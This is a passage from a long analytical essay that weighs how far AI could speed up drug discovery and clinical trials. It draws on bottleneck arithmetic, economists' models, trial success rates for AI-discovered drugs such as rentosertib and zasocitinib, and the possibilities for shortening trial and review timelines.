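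- A small number of scientists make most of them, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR for 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool.
- Successful projects often begin small, with little money or support, so ingenuity seems to count for more than resources.
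- Most don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

He expects the work to take 5 to 10 years rather than one because of physical delays, since scientists can't expect every animal study or new instrument to succeed the first time. But he thinks very effective drugs could go from start to finish in about a year, which would leave time for "a few tries" within the decade.

He does not think intelligence can solve everything. The original essay lists five things that limit what even a very capable AI could do, as Amodei explains:

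- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments need the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow so quickly that even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
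- **People.** Laws, trial requirements and habits slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of these limits.
- **The laws of physics.** For example, computation requires a minimum amount of energy.

He considers the first three most important for biology, with human limits mattering mainly at the trial stage. He expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time, for instance by using cells in a dish to answer questions that now require live animals. The faster purification in Anthropic's vault project is a small example of AI shortening a physical step.

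Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei answers that AI will probably improve itself, but that extra intelligence helps less and less once other factors limit progress. This is reasonable if his list of limits is right, although a much smarter AI might also need fewer experiments.

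His reasons for the factor of ten are plausible, but some are weaker than others. Scientists who succeed once get more money and better staff, so repeated success isn't only a sign of skill. Some of CRISPR's 25-year delay was probably unavoidable, because sequencing DNA was slow and expensive in the 1980s. The argument about independent discoveries seems stronger, since a shortage of researchers does leave many ideas untested.

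The main difficulty is the other half of progress, which includes the long work of turning a tool into treatments. Amodei believes it mostly follows from the big discoveries. If it continued at its old pace instead, and simply added to them, progress would be 5.5 times as fast:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5

But if every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, Amdahl's law applies:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

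CRISPR looks more like the second case. After it became a gene-editing tool, the first medicine based on it still took 11 years.

### The price and pace of experiments

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks he gives too little attention to ordinary laboratory work. Nearly every project in molecular biology involves cloning, or copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells. This takes up to a week, and even then nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in bacteria. Human cells divide only about once a day. If a scientist spends a week thinking between week-long experiments, an AI that thinks instantly would only double the project's speed.

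Cost also limits how many ideas people can try. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but McCarty wrote in 2024 that it had stopped falling around 2020. A gene for one human protein costs several hundred dollars. Amodei's millions of AI copies would have to choose their experiments carefully, because if one million of them each ordered one $300 gene a day, the DNA alone would cost about $110 billion a year.

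Automation would help, but experiments often go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a reaction. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to detect an oily film in the dish that nobody had told it to look for.

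McCarty suggests switching from *E. coli* to a salt marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. The switch could take a day or two off many experiments. He also suggests cutting the price of DNA to a hundredth of today's, which would let biologists test far more designs. He thinks people could make these improvements without AI, though probably more slowly. These changes would also make powerful AI more useful once it arrived, because its ideas would be quicker and cheaper to test.

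### What economists say about bottlenecks

Economists have tried to measure how much slow tasks hold back fast ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) takes up Amodei's question of how much extra intelligence is worth. He models research as many tasks, all of them necessary. In his main example, slow tasks limit overall progress as much as they do in Amdahl's law.

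About a third of research spending goes to equipment, buildings and materials, and the rest goes to people. If AI made everything in that third infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the time would make it 1.5 times as fast, and moving the freed money to the remaining tasks would multiply the speed by another 1.5. If AI could replace only half of the equipment and materials, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

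Taking over people's tasks makes a much bigger difference. In this example, AI can't produce a tenfold speed-up, however intelligent it is, until it does about half of the tasks that human researchers now do. Once it does 80% of them, making machines ten times as productive is enough.

Powerful AI might well pass that threshold in laboratory biology. The eight researchers in the study by Hebenstreit and colleagues said that 73% of their project time went on mental work, although they doubted that AI could speed up all of it that much. Drug development is harder, and Benjamin Jones expects progress there may accelerate only modestly even with superintelligence, because experiments make up a large share of the work. The freed money also helps less there, because it can pay for more trial sites but can't shorten a five-year follow-up.

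The size of these effects depends on how strongly research tasks hold each other back. An earlier analysis of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found that the typical field came close to following Amdahl's law. That analysis measured how people's contributions combine, so its result might not apply to machines. Jones notes that a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast.

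Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the whole American economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". If companies had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, but the machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. This supports Amodei's distinction between a tool and a researcher, because machines have helped most by spreading to new tasks. In the same model, though, growth accelerates slowly. Even if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, explosive growth would not come until around 2060, after the last weak links had gone. Medicine could move faster or slower than the economy, but human trials are an obvious candidate for its last weak link.

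### How many rounds of learning fit into ten years

The table of latency and throughput treats new drugs as independent. For a poorly understood disease, researchers may need to see why one drug failed in patients before they can design a better one. These rounds can't run in parallel, so each one adds its own latency to the total time.

If AI designs a drug in six months, researchers need four years in total to learn whether the idea works, because Phase I takes a year and a half and Phase II takes two years. If it does work, Phase III, the review and the gaps between trials take another 4.8 years.

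years to approval = 4 × number of tries + 4.8

A drug that works on the first try reaches patients after 8.8 years, and one that works on the second try takes 12.8. If all the trials took half as long, each try would take 2.25 years and the final stage 2.8. A drug that works on the third try would then reach patients after about 9.6 years, just within a decade. Amodei's "few tries" within a decade therefore require trials to run at least twice as fast as they do now.

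Parallel tests can replace some of these rounds. Liu calculates that if ten independent drugs each have a 30% chance of passing Phase II, the chance that all ten fail is only about 3%. Three drugs tested one after another at the same odds would all fail about 34% of the time. When scientists have many ideas about a disease, testing them together is faster and less likely to end in complete failure than testing them one by one.

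But the ideas must really be different. If ten Alzheimer's drugs all depend on the same mistaken theory of the cause, they will all fail, and the ten trials will have tested only one idea. AI could help by proposing a wider range of theories. It could also learn more from each round, as Amodei expects, by choosing experiments that answer the most important questions first.

Teslo thinks AI needs faster trials mainly so that it can learn from them. Companies train their drug-design systems mostly on data from cells and animals, which match human patients imperfectly. Better systems need data from people, which come from trials, so the systems can improve only as fast as the trials run. She distinguishes small early trials, which mainly teach researchers about a drug and a disease, from large Phase III trials, which mainly confirm a result. Faster early trials would allow more rounds of learning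 even if Phase III trials took as long as they do now.

Diseases with a well-understood cause may need only one or two tries, but for ageing a single round could take decades.

### Whether discoveries get harder to find

Amodei's factor of ten also assumes that ten times the research effort yields ten times the discoveries. It may yield fewer, because when many researchers work at once, some duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes." *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research. If discoveries grow with the 0.75 power of effort (an invented figure), ten times the effort brings only 5.6 times the discoveries, and ten times the discoveries takes about 22 times the effort. Millions of AI copies could supply that effort, but copies of one model may produce similar ideas and so duplicate each other's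 work more than human scientists do.

The easiest discoveries may also come first. Inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an Economic Innovation Group article. The economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues conclude that each researcher now produces less progress because ideas have become harder to find.

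A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose AI raises research effort to ten times today's level and keeps it there, while each further advance takes more effort than the last. The time needed for 50 years' worth of discoveries then depends on how quickly the difficulty grows:

| The effort per discovery doubles after... | Time for 50 years' worth of discoveries |
|---|---|
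| Never | 5 years |
| 50 years' worth of progress | 7 years |
| 25 years' worth of progress | 11 years |
| 9 years' worth of progress, as in Eroom's law | 60 years |

If difficulty rises moderately, Amodei's range of 5 to 10 years still roughly holds. If it rises as fast as Eroom's law implies, a fixed tenfold increase would be no better than ordinary progress, because the industry kept up a steady flow of drugs only by doubling its spending every nine years.

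The last row is probably too pessimistic. Eroom's law describes the decline in approved drugs per dollar of research spending, and Teslo attributes most of that decline to rising trial costs, according to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*. If she is right, the law is weak evidence that ideas are running out. The trend also ended around 2010. AI might even reverse part of the problem, since it can draw on many fields at once, while human scientists, as Benjamin Jones notes, have to specialise more as knowledge grows. Research effort could also rise beyond ten times today's level, because companies can add copies of an AI much faster than universities can train biologists. They could not add laboratories and trial patients as quickly, so experiments would probably limit progress before ideas did.

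## Whether drugs found with AI succeed more often in patients

If laboratories and trial patients stay scarce, the number of new medicines depends largely on what share of the tested drugs work. About one in 13 candidates that enter human trials wins approval. Doubling that share would double the number of medicines from the same number of candidates. It would also save time, because each drug that fails in Phase II sets researchers back about four years.

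### Choosing the right target

Jeff Leiden, the Vertex chairman who called the ten-year forecasts "complete BS", blames most failures on the choice of target. When he joined the company in 2009, it had spent two decades on 20 research programmes and had produced one breakthrough product, which a rival's better drug soon made obsolete. Leiden (2026) writes in *Vertex's executive chairman*, a Fortune article, that scientists had generally made drugs that hit their targets, but the targets were the wrong ones. Vertex now works only on targets supported by human genetics or by the effects of an earlier drug. The article gives the company's success rate in trials as over 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry. The 70% figure is the company's own, and several of its successes are cystic fibrosis drugs that act on the same faulty protein, so they are not independent tests of the method.

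Jack Scannell, who coined the term "Eroom's law", and Jim Bosley made a mathematical version of this argument in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They measure the predictive validity of a laboratory model, such as a mouse with an artificial version of the disease, as the correlation between its results and those in patients. A correlation of 0 means the model is useless, and 1 means it ranks candidate drugs perfectly. They found that raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

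A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a company scores many candidates in a model and takes the best one into human trials. If the scores and the drugs' real quality both follow a bell curve, then:

expected quality in patients = correlation × expected top score

The top score among 10,000 candidates is about 3.85 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average, and among a million it is about 4.86. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen drug in the same unit.

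| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Starting from 10,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the expected quality to 1.94, and improving the model's correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 1.93. Testing more candidates helps so little because extremely good ones are rare, and because a poor model often gives its top scores to compounds that cure only mice.

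AI that designs more molecules mostly lengthens the list of candidates, while AI that better predicts how drugs will perform in patients raises the correlation between predicted and actual results. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as any other car. Faster design would not shorten that wait, but better prediction would mean that fewer of the drugs reaching Phase II fail there.

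### Targets with genetic support

Human genetics is probably the best existing way to choose better targets. Some people are born with a gene that makes too little of a protein, or a version that doesn't work. If they rarely get a certain disease, the protein probably contributes to it, and a drug that blocks the protein may help. People with a broken PCSK9 gene, for instance, have low cholesterol and few heart attacks, and companies have since made effective cholesterol drugs that block the PCSK9 protein. The company developing the imagined gut drug could look for similar evidence before spending anything on chemistry.

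Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug programmes with genetic evidence linking the target to the disease were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it. Cook and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in Phase II in an earlier review of AstraZeneca's projects. Of the projects with such a genetic link, 73% were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43% of the rest.

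Most candidates lack genetic support, so their likelihood of approval must be slightly below the overall average of 7.9%. If it is about 7%, the figure for genetically supported candidates is:

7% × 2.6 ≈ 18%

Even then, more than four in five drugs would fail. A gene acts from birth, but patients usually start taking a drug after the damage has begun. Mutations that increase production of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, cause early Alzheimer's, which is strong genetic evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease. Yet drugs that clear amyloid from patients' brains have only modestly slowed the disease. The factor of 2.6 may also overstate what genetics contributes, since diseases with a clear genetic cause could be easier to treat for other reasons.

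Genetic support for a drug's target complicates any comparison between AI-discovered drugs and others. A drug for a well-supported target should succeed more often than average, whether AI or people designed it.

### Results in Phase I and Phase II

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first analysis of clinical results from "AI-native" biotech companies, which have relied on AI from the start. These companies' molecules succeeded 80% to 90% of the time in Phase I, well above the historic average, but only about 40% of the time in Phase II.

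Whether 40% is an improvement depends on the benchmark. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, calls it comparable to historic averages. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same two rates from the data firm PitchBook, which compares the 40% with a current industry average of 29%. But PitchBook counted only 10 completed trials, presumably in Phase II, so 40% means four successes. If the true rate were 29%, four or more of 10 trials would still succeed about a third of the time.

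Jayatunga and colleagues offer the more natural explanation for why AI companies do well in Phase I: AI is good at designing or finding molecules with the properties a drug needs. PitchBook suggests that these companies choose better targets. This seems unlikely, because Phase I mostly tests safety, and the benefit of better targets should show up in Phase II.

IQVIA has since made a fairer comparison, looking only at small companies and comparing programmes with verified use of AI against similar ones without it. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, substantially more than their peers, while Phase II success rates were about the same. Roland argues that this is still good news, because if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. However, the group of programmes was fairly small, and industry-wide success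 rates did not change.

Several other assessments agree about Phase II. According to IntuitionLabs, even the 2025 paper that reported the trial of rentosertib, probably the best-known AI-discovered drug, says that such drugs have failed in Phase II about as often as others. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Sceptics quoted by Axios worry that AI companies perfect their compounds without accounting enough for differences between patients. If so, about 90% of new drugs could continue to fail.

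### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

No regulator defines the term "AI-discovered", so each count uses its own definition. An analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) found 117 "AI-enabled" treatments, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. IntuitionLabs reports that other trackers list more than 173 programmes. PitchBook had earlier counted 10 completed trials. If all of those were Phase II, PitchBook and the ASCO analysis probably included different drugs, because the number of completed trials can't fall over time.

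Most of the programmes IQVIA studied used AI to design a molecule for a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful did both. These uses need separate success rates, because a drug for a known target avoids much of the risk that usually ends projects in Phase II.

Some cases hardly fit any definition of a drug found with AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest treating patients with baricitinib, an arthritis drug that chemists had made years before, and the FDA later approved that use. Primack and Rychlewski mention a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck as perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. Software chooses which features of a patient's tumour to attack, the companies make a vaccine against them, and the patient receives it with the existing drug Keytruda. Merck and Moderna have announced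 that the treatment met its goals in a Phase III trial, where it kept cancer from returning or spreading. This is good evidence that AI can help patients, but every patient gets a different vaccine, so we can learn little from it about AI's ability to find one drug that works for many people.

Companies also have a motive to use the label selectively. Calling a drug AI-discovered attracts investors while the drug looks promising, and a company can quietly drop the term if the drug fails. IntuitionLabs relies on the companies' own statements about how they found each drug. Any success rate based on such statements is probably somewhat too high.

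### How many trials a reliable answer needs

Suppose four of the eight treatments that completed Phase II succeeded. The observed success rate would be 50%, compared with the ordinary 28.9%. But with only eight treatments, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 84%, so the true rate for AI-discovered drugs could be anywhere from about half the ordinary rate to almost three times it.

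More trials would narrow the range, but slowly. Imagine that ordinary drugs pass Phase II 30% of the time and AI-discovered drugs 45%, which would be a valuable improvement. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Under those conditions, the required number of completed trials is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)]² ≈ 77

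Even if all 60 treatments that have completed Phase I eventually completed Phase II, they would be too few. The calculation also treats the ordinary rate as exactly known. If researchers had to measure it at the same time in a matched group of other drugs, as IQVIA did, they would need about 160 trials in each group. They could detect a much larger improvement, or a large decline, sooner.

For now, individual drugs may be more informative than the overall rate, because it is possible to see what AI contributed to each.

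### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. It is the clearest test so far of whether AI can choose a drug's target. Insilico's software proposed TNIK, an enzyme that no approved drug is designed to block, and then generated molecules to block it. The company says both steps together took less than 18 months.

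In a Phase II trial in China, 71 patients took either a placebo or rentosertib, on one of three dosing schedules, for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Existing drugs for the disease usually only slow the decline, so a real increase would be a notable advance.

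Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, however. The 95% range was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the best group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. The average difference between the groups was 118.7 millilitres, and combining their ranges gives a rough 95% range of −11 to 248 for that difference. There is still a small chance, therefore, that the drug did nothing for lung capacity. Picking the best of three dosing schedules also makes a lucky result more likely. Two earlier drugs for the same disease, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa, looked good in Phase II and then failed in Phase III.

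Rentosertib's Phase III trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine announced that it dosed the first patient on 9 September 2026. The trial will enrol about 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks, more than four times as long as in the earlier trial. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, between late 2029 and late 2030.

Insilico calls its trial of rentosertib the first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. That claim is open to dispute, because Generate:Biomedicines began a Phase III trial of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI, in December 2025. GB-0895 blocks an inflammation signal that an approved asthma drug already blocks, so its target is much less risky than TNIK, the target of rentosertib. Success for GB-0895 would therefore mainly show that AI can improve on a molecule, while success for rentosertib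 would show that AI has picked at least one good target.

### Zasocitinib

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The biotech company Nimbus developed it with software from Schrödinger, and the drug maker Takeda later bought the drug. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review, based on Phase III results from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the agency should decide by mid-March 2027.

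If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will probably call it the first approved AI-discovered drug. Others will object that Schrödinger's software relies heavily on physics. It calculates how strongly a molecule should bind to a protein from the forces between their atoms, and uses machine learning mainly to search more molecules than it could simulate one by one. Whether that counts as AI discovery or computational chemistry depends on the definition. LEAP's forecasting question, for example, includes only AI methods that became available after 2022, which would exclude both zasocitinib and rentosertib because they were already in human trials by then.

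Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. People chose this target, and the evidence for it was strong. Some people carry genetic variants that weaken TYK2 and make psoriasis less likely, and the FDA approved another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, in 2022. Zasocitinib's good Phase III results therefore don't show that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

The zasocitinib results do suggest that computers can help design a better molecule. In a direct Phase III comparison, zasocitinib did significantly better than Sotyktu, as Chu reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. Both drugs block the same enzyme, so the difference presumably comes from the molecule or its dose. The gain for patients is real but limited, because they could already take a similar pill.

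### Drugs that failed

IntuitionLabs describes four of the main disappointments. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the fifth, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS.

| Drug and company | Disease | Main use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designing the molecule | Missed its goals in Phase I; abandoned in 2022 |
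| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Choosing the target | Safe enough, but did not work in a mid-stage trial in 2023 |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matching a known compound to the disease | Dropped in 2025 despite an early positive sign in Phase II |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Designing the molecule | Halted in 2025 after two deaths linked to treatment |
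| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS | Choosing the target | Did not get beyond an early trial |

DSP-1181 shows that speeding up laboratory research can make little difference. In January 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, after less than 12 months of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped it two years later. The company had saved more than three years of research on a drug it could not use, though learning this sooner had some value.

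BEN-2293 and VRG50635 are more relevant to Scannell and Bosley's argument, because software helped choose their targets. The companies that developed them drew on large collections of biological data, but neither drug helped patients enough for development to continue. Two failures are too few to show that the approach doesn't work, since about 70% of ordinary drugs fail in Phase II. But they show that an AI system can find a convincing pattern in patients' data that doesn't lead to a useful treatment.

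Recursion has reported better results for REC-4881, a drug for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with growths, which often become cancerous. The company says the drug reduced the total burden of growths by a median of 43% after 13 weeks and 53% after 25. Later data may not confirm these results, since REC-994 also looked promising at a similar stage.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, has more money than any of these firms but no results in patients. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion that November. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports "positive preclinical results" for its own cancer and immune-disease programmes and for those it shares with partners. These results come from laboratory and animal work, so outsiders can infer little from them about success in patients.

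Hassabis originally expected the first trial by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. In November he declined to give a new date, but said that the company's submissions to regulators were on track and that it would have more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*).

Isomorphic is not unusually slow. In the count of 117 AI-enabled treatments, the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase I trial, and Isomorphic would reach that age in 2027 or 2028. The delay is awkward mainly because Hassabis has said that AI could cut drug discovery to a few weeks. His company has had some of the best AI in the field for five years, plenty of computing power, and partners such as Eli Lilly and Novartis, but it is still preparing for its first trial. It spent part of that time building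 its design system, so later drugs could come faster.

Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way, and Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wants a platform that can "do hundreds of drugs a year". If he means candidates, 300 a year would yield about 24 approvals at ordinary success rates. Hundreds of approved medicines a year would be several times the 79 launched worldwide in 2025. Isomorphic's success rate in patients will determine which outcome is closer, and nobody will have useful evidence about that rate before the late 2020s.

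### Vertex and the 50 AI firms

Leiden doubts AI partly because of a test Vertex ran. About 50 AI firms searched Vertex's data on 10,000 compounds, and none found a drug that worked. According to JRJ, he also said that AI did not work on its own, and that the companies claiming it did, most of which Vertex had looked at, could not really do it.

The 50 failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the firms all worked from the same data. If each firm had an independent 6% chance, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, so no successes would be strong evidence. But if none of the 10,000 compounds was close to a good drug, or if the measurements left out whatever mattered, all 50 firms would fail together. Ten thousand is also a small collection for an industry that can test millions of compounds in a few days.

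Leiden has given only a brief account of the test, and the significance of the result depends largely on what he means by a drug that worked. If he means an approved medicine, a complete lack of success is unsurprising, because approval takes many years and most candidates fail. The result is much more damaging if he means a compound worth testing in animals. It would also help to know whether Vertex's own chemists had found anything in the same data, and when the firms did the work, since AI from 2020 and AI from 2026 are very different.

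The test suggests that a drug company that hands an existing dataset to an AI vendor should not expect a medicine in return. It is weaker evidence about AI that can order new experiments. Leiden's explanation of Vertex's success supports this reading, because if the choice of target matters most, AI was never likely to help most by searching a list of compounds.

### The likelihood of approval if the early results hold

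The next table shows the likelihood of approval if only the success rates in Phases I and II change, and the later rates stay at the ordinary 57.8% for Phase III and 90.6% for the application and review. The Phase I rate for the 2024 analysis is taken as 85%, the middle of its range.

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drugs | 52.0% | 28.9% | 7.9% |
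| IQVIA's finding: better Phase I, ordinary Phase II | 75% | 28.9% | 11.4% |
| Jayatunga and colleagues' rates | 85% | 40% | 17.8% |
| The same, with the lowest Phase II rate that fits 4 successes in 10 | 85% | 12% | 5.3% |
| The same, with the highest | 85% | 74% | 32.9% |

If the 2024 rates held, AI would more than double the likelihood of approval, from about one in 13 to more than one in six. That is about the same improvement as choosing targets with genetic support. But there are so few Phase II results that AI-discovered drugs could be worse than ordinary ones or four times as good, as the last two rows show. IQVIA's 11.4% is probably the safest estimate for now, because it comes from the most careful comparison and doesn't depend on a handful of Phase II successes.

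The rise in approvals per candidate also overstates the savings, because early trials are smaller and cheaper than later ones. The next table shows how many drugs would have to enter each phase to produce 50 approvals.

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drugs | 630 | 330 | 95 |
| IQVIA's finding | 440 | 330 | 95 |
| Jayatunga and colleagues' rates | 280 | 240 | 95 |

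On IQVIA's figures, AI would let companies run about 190 fewer Phase I trials, but no fewer Phase II or Phase III trials. On the more hopeful figures, they would also run about 90 fewer Phase II trials. In every row of the table, 50 new medicines still require about 95 drugs to go through Phase III. That number would fall only if AI-discovered drugs also succeeded more often in Phase III, and too few have reached that phase for anyone to measure whether they do.

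## How far clinical trials and approval can be shortened

Even if AI raises success rates, companies will still have to take dozens of drugs a year through Phase III, which lasts an average of 38 months according to *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US government. Phase II averages 34 months and Phase I about 28, but the phases overlap, with Phase II usually starting about 17 months after Phase I begins. AI or new rules could cut the time spent on administration, but the rest is spent waiting for patients to get better or worse.

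### Where the time goes

Before a trial starts, the company writes a plan, gets permission and signs contracts with hospitals. The hospitals then recruit volunteers, treat them and follow their health, and the company analyses the results. A long gap often follows before the next trial, and the regulator's review comes after the last one.

The table divides the 8.3 years, or about 100 months, that a typical drug spends between its first human trial and approval. Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, gives 100 months as the average for the 20 companies that spend most on research, seven months more than in 2020. The split between recruitment and treatment and today's figure for analysis are both assumptions. The fast version uses roughly the best times companies and regulators have achieved, with recruitment assumed to take half as long.

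| Part | Today (months) | Fast version (months) | Limit set by the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up three trials | 15 | 6 | None |
| Recruitment | 30 | 15 | How many people have it |
| Treatment and follow-up | 25 | 25 | How soon benefits and harms appear |
| Analysis | 6 | 3 | None |
| Gap between Phases II and III | 14 | 2 | None |
| Review | 10 | 2 | None |
| Total | 100 | 53 | |

Trials and review could therefore take about half as long without any improvement in the drugs, roughly the speed that Amodei's "few tries" within a decade would require. But every part of the process would have to reach its best level at once, and the clinical phase has recently grown longer. It averaged 83.1 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 and 89.8 months for those approved in 2014–2018, while the regulatory phase shrank from 13.6 to 11.7 months, according to CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial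 Timelines is Likely to Continue*.

### Set-up, recruitment and gaps

A US trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can add as much as 13 months, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator, so a trial can start within 70 days of its plan being finalized. China makes companies commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying. In 2021, its share of the world's Phase I trials overtook that of the United States.

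Much of the American delay comes before the application. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for an advisory meeting with the FDA and its application to start trials. Some of that time goes on necessary animal tests, but companies also collect data that the FDA does not need at this stage, because the agency has never made its requirements clear. HHS thinks clearer rules could save 6 to 12 months. Its plan aims to win trials back from China and Australia, so HHS has a reason to stress the difference. Teslo, who favours a system like Australia's, reports a smaller difference. In informal interviews, industry leaders said that Australian sites start about twice as fast as American ones.

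Faster recruitment would probably save the most time. McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* notes that the best companies already set up a trial in about two months and close one in about a month, while treatment time is often fixed. Yet Phase III sites now enrol fewer patients per month than before. AI can search health records for people who qualify, and companies could relax entry criteria that exclude many patients. But faster drug discovery would also increase the demand for volunteers. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply about 1,700 Phase III patients per drug, so testing the 95 drugs that yield 50 approvals takes about 160,000 patients. Ten times as many approvals would take about 1.6 million, unless trials became smaller or more drugs succeeded.

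Cancer trials show how much time practical problems can add. Many advanced cancers grow within months, so researchers can soon see whether a drug is working. Even so, the three phases of trials take almost 12 years for cancer drugs and almost 8 for other drugs, according to CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration*. Cancer trials involve more countries, more hospitals and more visits per patient, and they struggle to find volunteers.

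The gap between Phase II and Phase III may be the easiest part to cut, because no patients are being followed for a trial during that time. Tufts University researchers found that 82% of drugs outside the FDA's faster routes had such a gap, which lasted 17 months on average (*Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2021). The average across all these drugs, including those with no gap, is about 14 months. Companies use the time to choose a dose, plan the next trial, scale up manufacturing and consult regulators. AI could analyse the Phase II results and draft a plan within days, but one company said that finishing the plan with regulators alone takes four to five months.

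In April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, in which it receives signs of benefit and harm as they emerge, instead of waiting for the company's final analysis. Its long-term aim is a continuous trial with little or no pause between phases. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, said the approach could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). Saving months seems realistic, but saving years would require more than eliminating the entire gap between phases, and seeing data earlier does not shorten the time tumours take to respond.

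### AI-written documents and simulated patients

Anthropic's founders have told investors that AI can write trial reports in minutes instead of months. The best measurement of such savings is for a related task, summarising laboratory and animal data for an application to begin human trials. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system more than 30,000 pages of source documents for two of Takeda's drugs. It wrote first drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, while experienced writers estimated that the job would take about 100 hours.

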